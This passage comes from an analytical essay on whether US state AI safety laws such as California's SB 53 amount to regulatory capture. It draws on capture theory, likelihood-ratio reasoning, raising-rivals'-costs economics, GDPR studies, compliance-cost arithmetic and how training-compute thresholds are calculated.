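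Corrosion can happen without any repeal. An agency may stop inspecting, or companies may arrange their business so that the most lenient regulator supervises them. A federal agency may also displace stricter state rules (preemption). In the 1990s and early 2000s, two US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks and savings institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss cite these rulings as an example of corrosion, though each would still need to meet all three requirements.

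In *Conclusion*, the book's final chapter, Moss and Carpenter judge that industries now try to weaken regulation more often than to expand it. One reason is that health, safety and environmental rules cover many industries at once, whereas the older agencies each supervised one. Another is that companies can unite behind lower costs more easily than behind an entry barrier, which helps some of them and hurts others. The divided response to SB 53 fits the second reason.

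Carpenter and Moss think lighter regulation is less likely to count as capture when voters repeatedly choose a government that promises it than when a regulator quietly stops enforcing a law. The absence of a federal law is therefore not enough to support Pritzker's charge against Washington, since some voters may have wanted that outcome.

### Weak and strong capture

Capture also varies in how much damage it does. Moss and Carpenter describe this with four quantities. *B* is the benefit of a regulation to the public, *K* is its cost, and *C* is what capture takes away, either by reducing the benefit or by adding to the cost. The fourth, *η* (the Greek letter eta), is the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth choosing over something else. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

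*B* − *K* ≥ *η*

Capture is strong if it reverses that judgement, so that

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and it is weak if the regulation remains worth having. The dividing line is the value of *C* at which the two sides are equal, *C*′ = *B* − (*η* + *K*).

Suppose a safety law brings benefits worth $100 million a year and costs $60 million, and the alternative is no law, so *η* is zero. Without capture, the public gains $40 million, and capture is weak if it reduces that gain by less than $40 million. If companies persuade the legislature to drop an audit and the loss is $15 million, capture is weak because the public still gains $25 million. Repealing the law would lose that $25 million, while restoring the audit would add $15 million, and even a partial repair would help.

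If capture costs $55 million instead, the law leaves the public $15 million worse off than if it had never passed. If reformers recover only $10 million of the $55 million, the law still does $5 million of net harm, and repealing it would be better. A complete repair would be better than repeal because it would restore the full $40 million benefit, but reformers may not be able to achieve it while the same companies, officials and procedures remain in place. Moss and Carpenter therefore advise either resolving the capture or removing the regulation.

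In cases of corrosive capture, removing the law or agency may only give the companies the rest of what they wanted. Moss and Carpenter recommend replacing it with something that works, and they cite France's decision to set up a new medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator.

The size of *η* can determine whether capture counts as strong. If lawmakers could replace the law in the first example with one that yields $30 million, *η* would become 30 and the dividing line would fall to $10 million. The same $15 million loss would then count as strong capture, although the public would still be $25 million better off than with no law.

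Heavy influence does not always make capture strong, either. A law with benefits of $200 million and costs of $60 million could lose $90 million to capture and still leave the public $50 million ahead. A marginal law with benefits of $65 million and the same costs would become harmful after losing only $10 million. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, based on their contributors' case studies and the wider literature, but nobody has counted how often it occurs.

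Much of the disagreement over AI laws is about *B*. Someone who agrees with President Trump that the danger to humanity is a hoax will put the benefit of preventing it near zero. On that view, SB 53 does more harm than good even if no company influenced its text, and the right criticism is that the law is unnecessary. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely may put *B* so high that the law is worth keeping despite heavy company influence. These two people could agree about what Anthropic did and still disagree about whether to repeal the law.

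### How an honest regulator can favour large companies

A regulator can treat large companies better than small ones without being captured. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows this with a mathematical model in which a regulator must approve products before companies can sell them, as the FDA does with medicines. Companies in the model have no political influence over the regulator, yet large and early companies still do better than others.

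The regulator does not know how dangerous a new drug is, and learns from trials. It wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, and it can't recover that reputation by withdrawing a drug that has already hurt people. Waiting helps because each further trial result reduces the chance of a mistake. But patients who want the drug press for a decision, so waiting also hurts the regulator politically. The regulator approves the drug once its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, which is higher when the regulator is more certain of the estimate.

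The advantage of large companies comes from how quickly certainty grows. The regulator's remaining uncertainty after testing a product for a time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/*σ*²)

where *s* is its uncertainty at the start and *σ*² measures how much chance affects the trial results. Uncertainty at the start has two parts, one about the product and one about the company that made it. Give each part a value of 1, and let *σ*² also be 1. For an unknown company, *s* is 2. For a company whose many earlier products have made its standards familiar, *s* is close to 1. To bring the uncertainty down to 0.5, the regulator must test the familiar company's drug for one unit of time and the unknown company's drug for one and a half.

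Large companies submit more products, so regulators get to know them better. As a result, among drugs that are eventually approved, those from large companies are approved sooner. This can happen even if a familiar company's safety record is somewhat worse than average. The regulator knows roughly how bad the company is, and may find that easier to deal with than a company it knows nothing about.

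Companies that enter a market early gain in a different way. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment that works for them stop pressing the regulator for another. If a disease has 1,000 patients and the first drug cures half of them, approving it satisfies 500 people. A second drug that would cure 60% of patients is better, but only 500 people are still waiting, so approving it satisfies 300. The regulator therefore has less reason to hurry over the better drug, leaving aside any drugs it expects to arrive later. Large companies benefit too, because they can often afford to enter a new market first. They can also survive a long review that would bankrupt a start-up.

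These results depend on Carpenter's assumptions. If the regulator learned nothing about a company from its earlier products, familiarity would give the company no advantage, and if treated patients pressed for better drugs as hard as untreated ones, arriving first would matter much less. Carpenter also takes companies' decisions to submit products as given and assumes that the regulator remembers everything. He concedes that the advantage of familiarity might disappear if the regulator let a first impression bias all its later judgments.

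Carpenter's model shows that Stigler's method can find capture where none exists, but it doesn't show that the FDA is free of capture. When Carpenter adds political influence for companies to the model, the advantage of arriving first grows, so both explanations can be true at once.

Researchers can distinguish capture from public-interest regulation by looking for results that only one explanation predicts. The US General Accounting Office found in 1995 that companies with more submissions got faster drug reviews, which fits both explanations. But if familiarity is the cause, larger companies' advantage should shrink or vanish among companies with the same number of past submissions. The public-interest explanation also predicts that the advantage of arriving first depends on how well patients have organised, whereas capture theory predicts that it depends on how well producers have.

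None of the three state AI laws requires approval before an AI model's release, so the theoretical model does not apply to them directly. It would apply to the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023. Such an agency would soon know OpenAI well, and might therefore license its models faster than a newcomer's without intending to favour the company.

### Three famous cases, re-examined

In 1927, the year it began regulating American broadcasting, the Federal Radio Commission decided not to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. A wider band would have made room for more stations. In the standard account, the commission refused because existing broadcasters wanted to keep competitors off the air.

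Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, found that every major interest group had publicly opposed a wider band. Broadcasters disagreed at the commission's hearings. According to Wallach, some were the strongest supporters of expansion, while engineers feared interference and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. Manufacturers worried that new frequencies would make existing radio sets obsolete. They had money at stake too, so the record does not show that the decision was free of commercial interests. But it removes the reason for singling out the broadcasters, and Moss and Carpenter describe the evidence of capture as "essentially zero".

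The Minerals Management Service (MMS) is a harder case. It regulated offshore oil drilling in the United States and collected the government's revenue from it. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. Investigators had already reported that some MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. Commentators quickly concluded that the companies had captured the agency, and within about a month the government announced that it would break it up.

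The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) describes research by Christopher Carrigan that questions this story. Most of the misconduct took place among the revenue collection staff, whose operation was centred in Colorado. The staff who regulated drilling belonged to a separate unit and worked mainly near the Gulf. Carrigan accepts that poor regulation contributed to the disaster, but he attributes much of it to Congress, presidents and the public, who had all pressed the agency to promote energy production. For most of the agency's existence, Congress had also paid little critical attention to its safety work.

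The separation between the two units was not a complete defence. Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 news report on a government inquiry that found fraternising and drug use at an MMS office in Louisiana. Oil companies may also have helped create the political demand for drilling. Even so, Carrigan's findings mean that an investigator should look beyond the agency. If voters and Congress wanted more drilling, replacing the agency's staff or dividing its functions would not have made it much stricter. Carrigan (2012) found in *Structured to Fail?* that American regulators with other duties performed worse on average than those without, but also that dividing such an agency can make matters worse, because the parts still need to work together.

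Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closer than any other American example to meeting their standard. The board kept new airlines out, as Stigler had noted, and passengers paid higher fares as a result. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that domestic fares were as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher than they would have been without regulation. That year, a Justice Department official told a Senate hearing that regulatory agencies, including the board, had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated.

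The harm to passengers and the benefit to airlines are therefore well supported. Carpenter and Moss find weaker proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the board's decisions. Wallach, drawing on a 1985 history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, recounts that the leaders of the board and of similar commissions later came to accept the criticism and began to dismantle their own rules. This also counts against complete capture, since officials wholly under the airlines' control would have been unlikely to do that.

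### How far one piece of evidence should move a reader

If even the airline case falls short of full proof, nobody is likely to prove or disprove capture in a law that is a year old. Readers must judge from incomplete evidence, and they can do so more carefully by asking how much more likely each sign would be if the rule were captured than if it were not. Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio:

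likelihood ratio = (chance of seeing the sign if the rule is captured) / (chance of seeing it if the rule is not captured)

A reader applies the likelihood ratio by multiplying it by the odds they gave before seeing the sign. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a law is captured gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the ratio is 2, the new odds are 0.5, or a 33% chance. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while evidence with a high ratio is diagnostic.

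The percentages in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Sign | Chance if captured | Chance if not captured | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company gains from the law | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A large company lobbied for the law | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| Records show that legislators added a clause at a company's request, against their own experts' advice and with no public reason | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |

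Stigler's method relies on the sign in the top row, which is very common in captured rules but nearly as common in others, so it barely changes the reader's estimate of the probability of capture. The sign in the bottom row is strong evidence of capture because an honest process would rarely produce it. Failing to find such records is only weak evidence against capture, because most captured laws would lack them too. The likelihood ratio for not finding them is 70% divided by 98%, or about 0.71, which lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 15%.

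Weak signs also leave people who disagree roughly where they began. Someone who starts 60% sure that a law is captured will be 64% sure after learning that a large company gains from it, while someone who starts at 20% will be at 23%. They are still about 40 percentage points apart.

The accuser has to say which kind of capture they are alleging before assigning probabilities. An exemption for small developers is less likely in a law that incumbents designed to keep competitors out, so it should lower a reader's estimate of entry-barrier capture. The same exemption would be unsurprising in a law that companies had weakened, so it may leave the estimate of corrosive capture unchanged or even raise it.

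Several signs of capture can together make a strong case, but only if each adds new information. Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.33, would raise a 20% estimate of the probability of capture to 44%. But if a company supports a law, profits from it, praises it in public and sends lobbyists to help its sponsor, all four signs may follow from the fact that the law costs the company little. In that case, they deserve hardly more weight than one sign.

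## Who bears the cost of compliance

Large companies gain something from most rules, so their gaining from one is weak evidence of capture. How much each company pays to comply is better evidence, at least for judging the charge that incumbents use safety laws to keep competitors out. The charge is plausible if a law costs entrants a lot and incumbents little, but if only incumbents pay, it is hard to see what they would have gained by asking for the law.

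### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes when a company profits from raising its competitors' costs. Economists had mostly studied predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until a rival gives up. The predator loses money immediately in exchange for profits that may never come. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require this initial loss. The rival cuts its output even if it stays in business, and the predator can raise its own price at once. A government rule can have the same effect. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the predator almost nothing.

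Most rules cost the incumbent something too. It gains if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the incumbent's own average cost, which is its total cost divided by its output. Salop and Scheffman modelled a market with one dominant company and many small rivals. If the dominant company keeps its output unchanged, their model implies that

price increase = *m* / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*) × *r*))

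Here *m* is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and *s* is the dominant company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, buyers cut their purchases by *d*% and rivals expand output by *r*%.

Suppose a rule adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost, the incumbent has half the market, *d* is 1 and *r* is 2. The price then rises by $5. If the rule adds $3 to the incumbent's average cost, the incumbent makes $2 more on every unit and has a reason to lobby for the rule. But if buyers can easily do without the product, so that *d* is 3, the price rises by only $2.50 and the incumbent loses 50 cents a unit.

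If an AI law requires developers to write a safety framework, a developer spends about the same on it whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. The expense raises its average cost but not its marginal cost, so rivals already in the market have no reason to charge more. An incumbent can therefore gain from the rule only if the rule drives a rival out of the market or discourages a newcomer from entering. Fixed costs can deter newcomers because a company has no reason to enter a market unless it expects to cover all its costs.

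*A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) models lobbying as an auction in which the companies that want a rule must outspend those that would lose from it. An established rival has already paid for its factories and would lose income from them, so it will spend heavily to oppose the rule. A company that has not yet entered the market has less to lose and will spend less, although its output would have pushed the price down just as much. Salop and colleagues therefore call keeping out new entrants a "better buy" than constraining existing firms. If they are right, the companies most exposed to capture that creates barriers to entry are the least likely to appear at a legislative hearing.

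They also found that a single dominant company cannot gain from a rule that raises only its own costs, because it could already have restricted its output if that were profitable. A group of competing companies can gain if the rule makes all of them produce less, because it has the same effect as an illegal agreement to limit output. A yearly audit would not have this effect, because its cost does not depend on output. A joint slowdown in AI development, which four large companies endorsed in September 2026, is closer to a rule that limits output.

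According to Salop and colleagues, investigators can rule out raising rivals' costs as the explanation for a rule if the rule is not a plausible way to do so. Showing that it is plausible does not prove the explanation, because the same rule can make consumers better off and also raise some producers' profits.

### A fixed cost of $5 million

Suppose a safety law costs every developer, regardless of size, $5 million a year in staff, testing and audit fees. The table shows the burden on three companies, first when the law applies to all developers and then when it applies only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

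| Annual revenue | Burden if the law covers everyone | Burden with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $100 million | 5% | None |

Without the threshold, the smallest company would pay 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest, enough to turn an expected profit of 4% of revenue into a loss. The threshold removes this problem, but the $600 million company still pays about 17 times as large a share as the largest. The remaining disadvantage falls on medium-sized challengers, which may worry an incumbent most.

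A threshold also creates a sudden cost for a company about to cross it. Suppose a developer makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. If its revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million, it makes another $4 million but has to spend $5 million on compliance, which leaves it $1 million worse off than if it hadn't grown. A company just below the threshold needs about $25 million in extra revenue to cover the cost of compliance.

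This matters less to a company that is growing quickly. A company whose revenue rises by 50% a year will gain that $25 million in about six weeks, while one growing at 5% will need a year. The state laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives a growing company time to prepare. If it takes in $520 million in 2027 and $780 million in 2028, its duties as a large developer begin in 2028, when $5 million is 0.64% of its revenue. Growth does not help a company pay if it loses money on every sale, and such a company would need to raise the $5 million from investors.

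The company could also sell itself to a larger developer that already has a safety framework and an auditor. Combining their compliance work might save most of the $5 million a year. A fixed cost therefore gives companies near the threshold a small reason to merge, even if nobody designed the law for that purpose. The saving is unlikely to decide the sale of a company worth billions.

### American workplace and environmental rules

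Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas made one of the best-known attempts to measure who gains from a costly safety rule. The working paper version of their study, *Predation through Regulation* (1985), examined whether rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) transferred wealth between companies in US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. Carpenter and Moss criticised the study for inferring intent from effects.

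Bartel and Thomas expected regulation to burden some plants more than others in two ways. Small plants might pay more per unit of output to obey the same rule, or inspectors might enforce the rule more strictly against some plants. To measure the burden on each industry, Bartel and Thomas used OSHA's fines and companies' spending on pollution control. They then estimated how the effect of that burden on wages and profits varied with an industry's average plant size, the share of its workers covered by union agreements and the share employed in the Northeast and Midwest. The wage analysis had 606 observations, each covering one industry in one year.

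The wage results supported them. Regulation was associated with lower pay in industries of small, non-union plants in the South and West, and with higher pay in industries of large, unionised plants in the North. At average levels of regulation, moving from the lowest to the highest share of northern employment raised the estimated wage by 5.4%.

The evidence on profits is much weaker for plant size, which is the factor most relevant to AI. In the main estimate, size made almost no difference to how regulation affected profits (the t-value was 0.31, against a usual standard of about 2). When Bartel and Thomas allowed the effect to fade as plants grew, they found a benefit from size that disappeared at about 205 employees and met only a looser statistical standard. They also calculated that, in industries with average unionisation and northern employment, regulation's total effect on profits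 was negative for both average-sized plants and the largest ones. Size seems to have reduced the losses but not produced a gain.

Bartel and Thomas suggested either that unions had taken most of the windfall as wages or that their own profit data were poor. They also compared whole industries, so they could not observe a large company gaining at the expense of a small one in the same market, which is what the theory of rivals' costs describes.

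Bartel and Thomas concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device". But by their own definition, predation requires harm to consumers as well as to competitors, and they acknowledged that their argument was incomplete without a full comparison of social costs and benefits. They cited other research that found the benefits of the rules fairly limited. However, their earlier work, *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (1982), found that inspections made companies comply and that compliance reduced injuries. The effect was small, with 10% more inspections cutting lost workdays by about 0.4%. Even so, a rule can favour some companies and protect workers at the same time.

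None of this shows who caused the uneven burden. Compliance may be cheaper per unit in a large plant for technical reasons. Some of the unevenness did come from official choices. The EPA's rules were stricter for new plants than for old ones, and OSHA inspected small plants more intensively, though that difference had almost disappeared by 1978. Proving capture would require evidence that the favoured companies or unions got officials to make those choices, which a regression of profits on fines cannot provide.

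### Market concentration after Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The GDPR restricts how companies collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and social media tools. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, using software that made the visits appear to come from a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

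One week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15%, and three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. In advertising, the number of links between websites and suppliers fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25.3%.

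By the end of 2018, overall supplier use and concentration had returned to their pre-GDPR levels. In advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues could not tell how much of the rebound was a true recovery, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and might have added even more without the GDPR. They also could not find a good comparison group of unaffected websites. Limited enforcement may also explain the rebound, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

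An effect of the law explains the timing much better than a slow trend does. But the study measured market shares, not prices, so it does not show that the big suppliers made websites pay more. It also does not cover who influenced the drafting of the GDPR. Google could have gained from the law even if it had opposed every clause. France's regulator later fined Google and Facebook a combined €310 million over their use of cookies. This suggests that the two companies did not control the agency, but it is little evidence of who influenced the original text.

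The mechanism is also probably different from the one in the $5 million example. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites kept large suppliers because they offered better products or lower legal risk. Something similar could happen under an AI law that exempts small developers. If a hospital or bank prefers a model whose developer has passed an independent audit, an exempt developer may have to buy an audit anyway or lose the customer. The exemption would then protect small developers less than it appears to.

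Later research on the GDPR is broadly consistent with this. Johnson's review, *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), found that most studies documented harm to companies, including harm to competition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that average costs were modest. One study it cites estimated that technology companies' profits fell by 2.1%, and another found that production costs rose by between 0.1% and 0.6%. It considers the uneven burden on small firms the more robust finding and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's data protection law does. The American AI laws already follow that design.

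### The burden under the AI laws

An estimate of what an AI law costs is useful here only if it separates fixed from variable costs and covers companies of different sizes. It also matters who made the estimate, because a company fighting the law has a reason to include every hour of staff time, while a supporter has a reason to leave costs out. Both should count only what a company would not have spent without the law.

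Leading developers already published safety frameworks before the states required them, so complying may cost them little extra. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year, and a company with $10 billion in revenue was already spending $4 million of that. The law costs this company another $1 million, or 0.01% of its revenue. A challenger with $600 million in revenue and no safety programme has to spend the full $5 million, or 0.83% of its revenue. This resembles Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that costs the predator almost nothing, and it is the best argument that SB 53 could help incumbents.

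Compliance is still a small burden compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. A single leading chip of 2023, running at its peak rate, would need 3,200 years, or about 28 million hours, to perform 10^26 operations. Chips rarely reach that rate. If one runs at 40% of it and costs $2 an hour to rent, the training run costs about $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. The $5 million for compliance would add less than 4%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues, in general terms, that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends. The fraction will grow if computing becomes cheaper and compliance does not, since smaller companies will then be able to train models above the threshold.

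The same proposal shows why compliance spending can understate a barrier. It would let governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on oversight, so that only authorised developers could train potentially dangerous models. A company that failed to get authorisation would lose its whole frontier business, even if it had spent little on compliance. The state laws contain no such requirement.

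Few companies are likely to meet both the computing and the revenue thresholds. New York will have a better count once large developers file their ownership details in 2027. How the state divides the running costs of its new AI office among these developers will affect competition. If ten developers split $10 million equally, each pays $1 million, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion but 0.17% for one with $600 million. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove the difference.

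Audits are probably the largest new fixed cost. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which supports independent audits, warns that small start-ups unable to undergo even a light one might decide not to launch products. Illinois avoids this by auditing only large developers, once a year. The federal draft would require an audit every six months, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the government could order more after a safety incident or a substantial change to a model. If each audit cost $1 million, the two scheduled each year under the federal draft would take 0.33% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $600 million, and 0.02% if it were $10 billion.

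European law protects entrants less, because it has no revenue threshold that automatically exempts small companies from the duties on the most powerful models. A developer with €100 million in revenue could therefore owe the same extra duties as Google. The maximum fine is also harder on small companies. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3% for any company with turnover below €500 million and reaches 15% for the developer with €100 million. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, but a start-up's investors will still take the maximum into account.

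### Costs passed to customers

Dario Amodei defended SB 53 partly by pointing out that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Whether those start-ups pay for the law through higher prices again depends on marginal cost. A fixed audit fee does not raise the cost of answering another question, so a developer facing competition has little reason to pass it on. But if the law required all developers to check every answer, at two cents each, and buyers and sellers were equally responsive to price, the price of an answer would rise by about one cent and developers would absorb the other.

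Legislators can also place duties directly on customers. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two companies, one that develops a base model and one that adapts it for a particular use. It finds that badly designed safety minimums can make AI less safe overall. If the law requires the second company to invest in safety, the base developer may cut its own investment and rely on its customer's. Better-designed rules can improve safety and benefit both companies.

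The state laws put their duties on the base developer, which makes this kind of free-riding less likely. A large developer that wanted to avoid the cost could lobby for rules on how customers use AI instead of rules on how it builds models. If it succeeded and safety suffered, that would be a form of corrosive capture, and the smaller companies that build products on its models would pay part of the compliance costs. Investigators who look only for barriers to new frontier developers would miss this kind of capture.

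### Metcalf's warning and the reply from thresholds

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in AI & Society, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. He observes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, but powerful organisations can use rules on a new technology to enrich themselves unjustly. He thinks few people have warned of this, and he describes a range of harms and injustices that captured safety laws would probably cause.

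In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that tends to protect incumbents. Legislators cannot gather enough information about a fast-moving technology to write detailed rules for it. Like Stigler, Dickinson expects large, well-organised companies to shape those rules. He would mostly leave AI to general law, which already lets people sue for harm and prosecutors punish fraud.

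The American laws put their main burdens on the largest companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as a standard way to exempt some organisations from burdensome duties and so encourage innovation. SB 53 exempts start-ups from its most expensive requirements, which makes it less likely that incumbents designed the law to keep them out. The exemption also removes the effect on price, because rivals whose costs have not risen have no reason to charge more.

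This reply works well against the claim that SB 53 is an entry barrier, but Metcalf warns more broadly about what safety regulation could become. A legislature that adopts a high threshold today can lower it later. Thresholds also don't stop companies from weakening the duties that remain. The California report concedes that thresholds are imperfect, since most risks vary continuously and a threshold divides companies sharply into two groups. A challenger with $600 million in revenue falls into the group with costlier duties, alongside companies many times its size.

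However, a high potential for capture does not show that any particular law is captured, because the conditions that worry Metcalf and Dickinson would also be present in an honest attempt to regulate AI. Dickinson's alternative, relying on courts, also has uneven costs and does not necessarily favour entrants. A lawsuit that a large developer can fight for ten years might bankrupt a start-up in the first year.

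### What the results would mean

The finding that critics cite most often, that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue, is very weak evidence of capture because any fixed cost has this effect, including the cost of a fire escape. If, for illustration, 95% of rules designed as entry barriers and 85% of other rules had this effect, a reader who began with a 20% estimate of capture should raise it to about 22%. A rise in market concentration after a law takes effect is only slightly stronger evidence, because a law meant to protect the public can also drive out companies that were profitable only when they ignored safety.

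An exemption for every company below $500 million is evidence that a law was not designed to keep out competitors. Suppose 10% of laws designed for that purpose would contain such an exemption, compared with 50% of other laws. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, which lowers the reader's estimate of the probability of entry-barrier capture from 20% to about 5%. The estimate should not fall to zero, because the law could still be aimed at challengers above the threshold. It should fall further if the large developers' costs turn out to be high and their prices do not rise. Low costs for everyone would also be evidence against an entry barrier, but we would also expect them if companies had weakened the law.

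The strongest evidence of capture would be a rule that is expensive for challengers and cheap for incumbents, passed when legislators knew of an equally safe alternative that spread the costs more evenly. Proving capture would still require evidence that incumbents worked to get the less even version, such as a large developer pressing the legislature to drop an exemption for small companies without offering a safety reason. If such pressure occurred in 20% of captured cases and 2% of others, observing it would raise the estimated probability of capture from, say, 20% to 71%.

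Scheduled reviews will offer chances to look for such evidence. SB 53 provides for regular reviews of its definitions, and the federal draft would require annual recommendations, beginning by January 2028, on whether to change its own. A large developer that asks for a lower revenue threshold at one of these reviews would be asking the government to impose costs on its smaller rivals. It might have a good reason if those rivals were training models as dangerous as its own.

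## Whether the rules follow measured risk

A large developer that asks for stricter rules on its smaller rivals may be right that their models are dangerous, and calculating compliance costs cannot show whether it is. An investigator can better judge the request by imagining the rule a legislator would write if they had the same evidence and cared only about reducing harm. The investigator can then compare that rule with the actual one and ask who gains from each difference.

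The AI Act contains a usable definition of risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The imagined legislator would not regulate everything, because a rule that costs more than it saves also leaves people worse off. Covering a model makes sense if

(fall in the yearly chance of harm) × (size of the harm) > (yearly cost of the rule)

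If an accident would cost $1 billion and the rule costs $5 million a year, the rule saves more than it costs only if it lowers the annual chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point.

AI rules can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Covering harmless models wastes money, and it helps incumbents if the models belong to their challengers. Missing dangerous models exposes the public to harm and saves money for the developers, whether they are incumbents or start-ups. Lowering the threshold at which the rules apply catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, so a legislature with an imperfect measure of danger will make some mistakes wherever it sets the threshold. Those mistakes become evidence of capture when they keep favouring the same companies and the legislature had a better measure available.

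### How developers estimate training computation

The state laws and the European rules on the most powerful models both start from the amount of computation used in training. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating it in large language models that use all their parameters on every piece of text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the computation in FLOP, *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

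A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A model can be trained with more than three times the compute of Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations and still use only just over a third of California's 10^26. Its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks in Europe, but would have no obligations under California's SB 53 unless it had also trained a model above that state's threshold. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train the model on about 42 trillion tokens.

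A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would finish the example model in about 104 days. Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, may have used 1.17 × 10^25.

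The choice of what to count can matter much more than the margin of error. California and the Commission both include later training, such as fine-tuning. The Commission also includes the computation a developer uses to generate private training data, even data it throws away. The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model that the new one learned from.

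### Why legislators use computation, and where it fails

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development, defends computation thresholds because they are objective and allow early intervention. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The paper also argues that such tests cannot find a failure nobody has thought of, though it would use them to adjust the threshold over time.

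*California SB 53* (2025) requires officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. None of these criteria favours incumbents, and all three would appeal to a legislator who cared only about preventing harm.

Outsiders can't yet reliably check which models a computation threshold covers. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, listed only three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 date from early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them. The three did not include Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software vulnerabilities had worried the White House a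 month earlier. Epoch may have lacked the information to estimate that model's training computation. But if the list was complete, California's 10^26 threshold missed one of the most dangerous models, even though it covered two ageing ones.

Computation is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. A fixed threshold therefore misses a larger number of capable models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

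Distillation is one of the clearest problems. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of private training text for a 20-billion-parameter model, which trains on five trillion tokens in all. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and training the small model takes 6 × 10^23. The total, 1.4 × 10^24, is about a seventh of the European threshold. If the Commission also counted the large model's training, the small model would be far above the threshold. But the threshold would then also cover harmless small models trained this way, so leaving out the large model's training has a public-interest explanation.

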